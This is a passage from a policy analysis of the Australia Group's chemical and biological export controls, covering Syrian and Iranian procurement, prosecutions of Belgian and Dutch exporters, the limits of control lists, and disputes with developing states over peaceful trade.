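The sanctions stopped the sale, but licensing officers had already approved it. Anthony also reports that American-led investigators in Iraq had earlier named one of the Syrian buyers as a front company for Iraqi purchases of aluminium. The responsible British minister was not certain that anyone had taken this into account. *UK government approved supply of lethal chemicals to Syria* reports that a parliamentary committee later called the approvals "irresponsible" and the claim that there had been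 no grounds to refuse the licences "grossly inaccurate".

### Goods that were not on the Group's lists

In 2003 a British exporter asked the authorities about a sale of ventilation fans to Syria. The fans were not on any control list, but officials assessed them under licensing procedures and found insufficient grounds to refuse. Hague told Parliament that Syria appeared to have diverted them to a chemical weapons facility. Officials apparently lacked information about the buyer, which a longer control list would not have given them.

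The same year, a shipment of monoethylene glycol, an industrial chemical, left the Netherlands for Syria's industry ministry. The United States warned the Dutch government that Syria would use the chemical in its missile programme. Belgian customs officers stopped the cargo but could only delay it. The chemical was not listed, Belgium could not impose a catch-all control on a Dutch exporter, and the Netherlands had no authority over a shipment leaving from Belgium.

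Dutch intelligence warned in 2006 that Syria could also use the chemical to make chemical weapons, and in 2008 the Netherlands raised this with the Group. The participants decided not to list it, arguing that licensing would disrupt a large commercial market and that governments could still use catch-all controls if they had information about a particular risk. Between 2008 and 2010 a Dutch company exported about 70 tonnes of the chemical to Syria. No public evidence links those deliveries to weapons, but the case shows how much the Group relied on catch-all controls that officials were reluctant to use.

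Belgium later prosecuted exporters over isopropanol, a common solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin. The Group does not list it, but the EU added it to a special list for Syria in July 2013. WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018) describes the EU measure as a ban. Anthony, who cites the regulation, says exporters needed prior authorisation, which fits the charge of exporting without a licence.

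Three Belgian firms sent 24 shipments of isopropanol and other solvents between May 2014 and December 2016. The New Arab reported that 168 tonnes of isopropanol went to Syria and Lebanon together, while Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) gives the figure for Syria alone. The firms said they had not known about the new rule and that their customers were private paint and varnish makers.

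An Antwerp court convicted all three firms in February 2019. Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's note on the case, reports that one manager received a 12-month prison sentence and another a suspended four-month sentence. The court suspended most of the fines, leaving about €200,000 to pay. The offence was exporting without permission, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the solvent had reached a weapons programme, and no public evidence shows that it did. But the French government had said that Syria had been trying to acquire isopropanol since 2014, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belgian firms prosecuted over Syria chemical exports*.

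A Rotterdam court also convicted a manager of exporting 128,000 litres of acetone to Syria, as Duane Morris reported. Both courts could punish exporters because EU sanctions are binding law. Neither the Group nor its other participants can punish a government that licenses a doubtful sale, as Britain did in 2012.

### Did the controls hinder Syria at all?

Syria had to work around the export controls. In June 2012 the Group said that Syria was using front companies in third countries to obtain listed items. A government that could buy openly would have little reason to do this. The Group is an interested party, but its claim is consistent with Iraq's earlier methods.

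Participants also acted together against particular purchases. Anthony found that their discussions became more intense when there was evidence of Syrian buying, and that they consulted governments along the transport routes as well as supplier governments. American diplomatic cables from December 2007 and January 2008 record such approaches to the Netherlands, Italy, Turkey and Greece. This cooperation could stop a shipment without a formal refusal. But no public source shows how many shipments it stopped or whether Syria then found the same goods elsewhere.

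Syria found at least one willing supplier, North Korea. In 2018 the UN Panel of Experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea reported more than 40 previously undisclosed North Korean shipments to Syria between 2012 and 2017. Some carried acid-resistant tiles suitable for a chemical plant. The Panel also described visits by North Korean technicians and a transfer of special valves and thermometers. Syria replied that the only North Korean experts in the country worked in sport.

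North Korea's shipments are better evidence that Syria could replace Western suppliers than that the Group had forced it to. Export controls may have pushed Syria towards North Korea by making such equipment harder to buy in Europe. But by 2012 Syria was also facing EU sanctions and a civil war, and the two countries had long been military partners.

In May 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons reported munitions, chemicals and equipment that Syria had not declared. This makes the earlier reassurances about European exports less reliable. When British and German officials said in 2013 that they had no evidence of diversion, nobody outside Syria knew the full extent of its programme. Inspectors have been trying to determine its extent since the Syrian government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities are cooperating. The Group's account of the discovery gives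 no quantities and names no suppliers. Any surviving purchasing records could show where the equipment came from and which orders suppliers had refused.

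## Can the controls work when suppliers and knowledge lie outside the Group?

If the Group's participants refuse a buyer, it can try another country, as Syria did with North Korea. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a briefing for the US Congress, Casey (2023) traces this problem to the decades after the Second World War. At first the United States was the leading supplier of many goods and the only supplier of some, so it could withhold them on its own. Once other countries had built up their industries, some American officials worried that controls imposed by the United States alone would hand sales to foreign competitors. By 1969 Congress required the president, before controlling goods, to consider whether buyers could get them elsewhere.

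Coordination among suppliers works only if the group includes most of them. Tucker (2010), in *The Future of Chemical Weapons*, argued that growth in the chemical trade had already made export controls less effective. Many developing countries could make their own fertilisers and pesticides. Multinational companies were also building plants in countries with cheap labour and looser environmental rules, and some of these plants could switch products quickly.

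A weapons programme therefore has more possible suppliers, and may also depend on them less. A country with its own chemical industry can make restricted precursors from simpler chemicals that nobody controls, as Iraq was trying to do when the Gulf War began. States with weapons programmes can also help their allies. Tucker cites a report that Iran helped Syria plan, build and manage five pilot plants to make precursors.

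Licensing officers have no export to refuse when a government converts an existing chemical plant to weapons production. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) might notice, but in 2008 they visited only 118 of the 4,478 general-purpose chemical plants open to inspection.

### Iran's suppliers, and when they sold

China and Russia have never joined the Group, and India joined only in 2018. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* (2019) names firms in all three countries as Iran's main suppliers of precursors and chemical equipment. Much of the evidence is old, and most of it comes from American sanctions and intelligence reports, so it covers only sales that US officials detected and chose to make public.

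The Chinese cases run from 1995 to 2011. The first involved three Hong Kong companies that had supplied precursors for mustard gas and sarin. It is weak evidence about Chinese controls because Hong Kong was still British territory. In 1997 the United States sanctioned two companies and five individuals from mainland China, along with another Hong Kong firm. One of the mainland companies had reportedly helped Iran build a factory for chemical production equipment, and the United States sanctioned it again in 2001. A branch of Sinochem, a large Chinese chemical company, reportedly supplied 500 tons of a nerve agent precursor in 1998.

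American intelligence last named India as a primary supplier for the second half of 1996, and Russia in 2001. The United States sanctioned two Indian companies in December 2005 and another two in August 2006, more than 11 years before India joined the Group. These cases are evidence of what suppliers outside the Group could sell, but not of how India has behaved since it joined.

Every precursor that Iran Watch names is on the Group's current list, so a longer list would not have stopped these sales. Chinese and Indian officials could have stopped many of them by applying the same list strictly. But membership in the Group did not guarantee strict controls, since the United States also sanctioned an Austrian and a German firm in 1995 for supplying Iran.

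American sanctions were a poor substitute for controls in the supplier's own country. They lasted two years and mainly cut firms off from US government contracts, assistance and export licences, which matter little to a company with no American business. The United States sanctioned one Chinese equipment maker repeatedly. In 2005 a US official complained that China had been unable to stop a trader whom the United States had first sanctioned in 1997.

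Iran Watch found fewer Chinese cases after 2011. China may have tightened its controls, American officials may have found less evidence, or Iran may have needed fewer imports. The CIA had judged in 2000 that Iran was "rapidly approaching self-sufficiency".

Governments outside the Group can still cooperate. In June 2006 customs officers in China, which is not a participant, stopped 2,000 kg of a listed precursor on its way to Iran, reportedly after a tip from the US embassy in Beijing. Iran Watch calls such cooperation rare.

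### Chloropicrin and a state with its own industry

Chloropicrin is a common industrial chemical that farmers use to fumigate soil. It is also a choking agent that armies used in the First World War and that Russia has allegedly used against Ukraine. MP-IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group* (2025), a commentary from an Indian defence think tank, describes the call for strict controls on chloropicrin exports as a significant outcome of the Group's July 2025 meeting. Participants repeated the call in June 2026. According to the Australia Group, OPCW reports had confirmed the use of riot control agents against Ukraine, but participants described the use of chloropicrin as alleged and asked the OPCW to investigate.

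However, the Group's own precursor list did not include chloropicrin. The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025), dated 1 October, has 91 entries, and chloropicrin is probably not among them because the list covers ingredients for chemical weapons, whereas chloropicrin is itself the agent. Participants can still require licences under their national laws or use a catch-all control, but they were asking the rest of the world to control a chemical that their own list did not cover. They updated the lists again in June 2026 but did not announce adding chloropicrin.

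Listing the fumigant would probably make little difference to Russia, which inherited one of the world's two largest chemical arsenals from the Soviet Union. Russia also has a large chemical industry, so it can presumably make a common fumigant without help. Export controls could not stop a determined government from producing the chemical at home, but they could force Russia to use domestic supplies or pay more, and they could keep companies in participating countries from contributing to an attack.

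The same applies to Novichok, the nerve agent that killed Dawn Sturgess in Britain in 2018. Soviet chemists had developed this family of agents in a secret domestic programme, so by the time of the poisoning there was little left that foreign suppliers could withhold.

### Why biology is harder to control than chemistry

A chemical weapons programme uses up its precursors and has to buy more. Frans van Anraat sent thiodiglycol to Iraq in 20 consignments, so officials had 20 chances to notice. But a biological programme may need to obtain an organism only once, because it can grow more. Iraq bought its bacterial strains years before the Group had a biological list, so refusing a later order could not have undone that purchase. Many pathogens also occur in nature.

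Biological equipment is also harder to single out. Vaccine makers and food companies use fermenters, and Iraq took some from its civilian plants. As the biotechnology industry spreads, more countries will have equipment that their governments could divert. Controls can still matter if a programme needs a specialised machine that local industry lacks, as Iraq's failure to obtain a suitable dryer suggests.

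Know-how is the hardest thing to control. A fermenter has to pass through a port, but a scientist can email a production method or teach it to a visitor. In 2005, three years after participants agreed to control these intangible transfers, the Group's chair, Shannon, still described them as a difficult issue. Licensing officers can assess a transfer only if someone recognises that it needs a licence and applies for one, and they cannot take back what a student has already learned.

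Brockmann reports that concern has shifted towards know-how shared through international research. Governments also apply different rules to controlled files that companies store or share through cloud computing. A foreign partner's purpose may also be unclear. German customs investigators reported in 2005 that Iran was using small university laboratories for research related to chemical weapons, so a request for help could have looked like ordinary academic cooperation.

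The Group's separate chemical and biological lists also fit the technology less well than they used to. Tucker describes yeast engineered to make a drug ingredient, and chemical factories that produced peptides (short fragments of protein) by the tonne. Someone could misuse such methods to make a toxin by a process that doesn't fit neatly into either category. The Group's participants discussed this convergence of chemistry and biology in June 2026.

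### Can the lists keep up with technology?

Brockmann finds that the Group has had no major reform in ten years, but has agreed changes to its lists more consistently than the other three export control arrangements. Both can be true because adding a chemical to a list is much easier than changing who belongs to the Group or what participants must tell each other.

The precursor list has grown from 50 chemicals in 1991 to 91. Only 40 of the 91 are on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which list the chemicals subject to the treaty's routine checks. The other 51 are evidence that suppliers can coordinate controls on chemicals the schedules leave out.

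Russia's absence has probably helped the Group, as one government had suggested to GAO. SIPRI (2024) notes reports that Russia had vetoed additions to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related technology. Without Russia, the Australia Group avoids such vetoes, but a large chemical producer remains outside its rules. Similarly, admitting China would let the Group cover far more of the world's supply, but China could then block any decision.

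Even without Russia, the Group works slowly. Brockmann lists infrequent meetings, the consensus rule and a lack of high-level political support as possible reasons. New technologies are also hard to describe in a list while their technical features are still changing. Governments that act early may restrict useful research and lose business, but if they wait, the technology may already be widely available.

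National lawmaking adds a further delay. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) said that Britain expected changes agreed in 2025 to take effect in early December 2026, at least 11 months later. This is much slower than the American update in 2020, though the British changes came from several arrangements at once, which may have added to the delay.

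At their June 2026 meeting, Australia Group participants discussed the benefits and risks of emerging technology, including artificial intelligence. The Group announced no specific control on AI.

In the meantime, many governments prefer to rely on catch-all controls and outreach to companies and researchers. Catch-all controls work only if officials know enough about the buyer, and British officials apparently did not when Syria ordered ventilation fans. Outreach can help provide this information, because a company that recognises a suspicious enquiry can report it.

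Outreach can also extend to companies outside the Group's member countries. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) describes new guidance to help chemical companies check their customers and spot suspicious orders. The OPCW's members include China, Russia and Iran, so its advice can reach firms that the Group cannot easily influence. But it will do little to stop a seller who knows what the buyer wants the chemicals for and does not care.

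The Group could do more of this work itself. Brockmann writes that, by its own count, the Group engages with about 50 outside states a year, but it has reported no regional dialogues since 2022. Its main public guidance is a US-produced handbook on the control lists, and it publishes nothing on specific problems such as how to control intangible transfers.

### Does the Group deny poorer states the trade the treaties promise?

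Many developing countries object to the Group on principle. Both weapons treaties promise cooperation for peaceful purposes, the biological one in its Article X and the chemical one in its Article XI. Critics say a self-selected group of mostly rich states is restricting peaceful trade through rules it agrees in private. Brockmann describes a perception that the Group is secret, exclusive and "cartel-like".

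China has taken this complaint to the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted China's resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and SIPRI reports that votes in favour rose from 78 to 94 and then 105. In the 2024 resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, states expressed concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries, and urged governments not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their obligations. The resolution does not name the Australia Group, and it also says states should not abuse the right to peaceful uses for proliferation.

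The Assembly adopted a fourth resolution in early December 2026. Wan and Cao (2026), reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, quote a foreign ministry spokesman who welcomed the vote and condemned the abuse of export controls. They do not give the vote count.

These votes reflected grievances beyond the Australia Group, so they are not a verdict on it. SIPRI found that supporters were also angry about national controls and Western sanctions, perhaps more than about the four arrangements. Many observers saw the resolutions as China's response to American restrictions on advanced computer chips, which have nothing to do with the Group. Some sponsors had their own reasons to dislike controls on chemicals. UN General Assembly (2024) records show that they included Russia and the former Syrian government, which was still hiding part of its chemical weapons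 programme.

However, the poorer states' complaint does not depend on those sponsors' motives. The Group's participants answer that licensing helps them carry out the treaties, which forbid states to help anyone acquire these weapons. SIPRI adds that neither treaty obliges a state to transfer a particular technology. This is a good answer to the claim that every refusal is illegal, but a refusal could still be unjustified, and the importer cannot appeal to the Group.

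The Australia Group also claims, without giving figures, that its measures have "a minimal impact on total trade" and affect sales to only a few countries. Total trade is a poor measure of the harm to a small country whose vaccine plant cannot get one essential machine. NTI notes that participants agreed to control the original 50 precursors worldwide. Buyers in other countries may therefore still face paperwork and delays, even if refusals affect only a few destinations.

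Western governments cite studies in which countries with export controls do more high-technology trade. Controls may make suppliers trust a country more, but countries that already trade in advanced goods also have more reason to adopt controls. SIPRI reports that sanctions are often a bigger obstacle to technology transfer than export controls. If so, changes to the Group would remove only part of what developing states object to.

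UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, gives the Group's defenders a firmer legal argument. It requires every state to maintain effective export controls, chiefly to keep these weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. China and other critics therefore cannot reasonably object to export controls as such. The Council's committee on the resolution has a mandate until November 2032, according to Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Non-Proliferation*.

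But the resolution does not require anyone to follow the Australia Group. The text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) only "calls upon" states to develop national control lists "when necessary", and it says the new obligations do not alter states' rights under the two weapons treaties. Both sides can therefore cite the resolution, and it does not settle whether a small group should write the lists that others use.

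### Many states use the lists, but few become adherents

Most states that have introduced export controls since 2004 use some version of the Group's lists, according to Brockmann. Some copy them directly, while others adopt the European Union's list, which includes them. The Philippines and Singapore, for example, use the lists without belonging to the Group.

Formal support is much rarer. Since 2014, the Group has allowed outside states to declare adherence, but only Kazakhstan had done so before Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025. Brockmann wrote that year that the parallel arrangement on missiles had four adherents and the one on nuclear supplies had six. Chile said in 2022 that it intended to adhere, but had not submitted its declaration by mid-2025.

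Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as second-class membership, or think that controlling the items covered by the treaties is enough. The benefits of adhering are also vague. The Group offers adherents more information and help with applying the rules, but adherence does not automatically lead to membership. Albania and Montenegro had an extra incentive to adhere because both want to join the EU and would have to apply its control list anyway.

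The small number of adherents therefore understates the Group's influence. A state may find the lists useful without wanting to endorse the Group. Formal adherence does not imply agreement with the Group's politics either. Kazakhstan, an adherent, voted for all three "peaceful uses" resolutions between 2021 and 2024.

A supplier country hinders a weapons programme more by enforcing the Group's lists than by declaring adherence to them. But a government outside the Group that copies the lists does not get access to the Group's confidential denial notifications. An officer in Singapore may therefore check an order against the same list as a German colleague without learning that Germany has just refused the same buyer.
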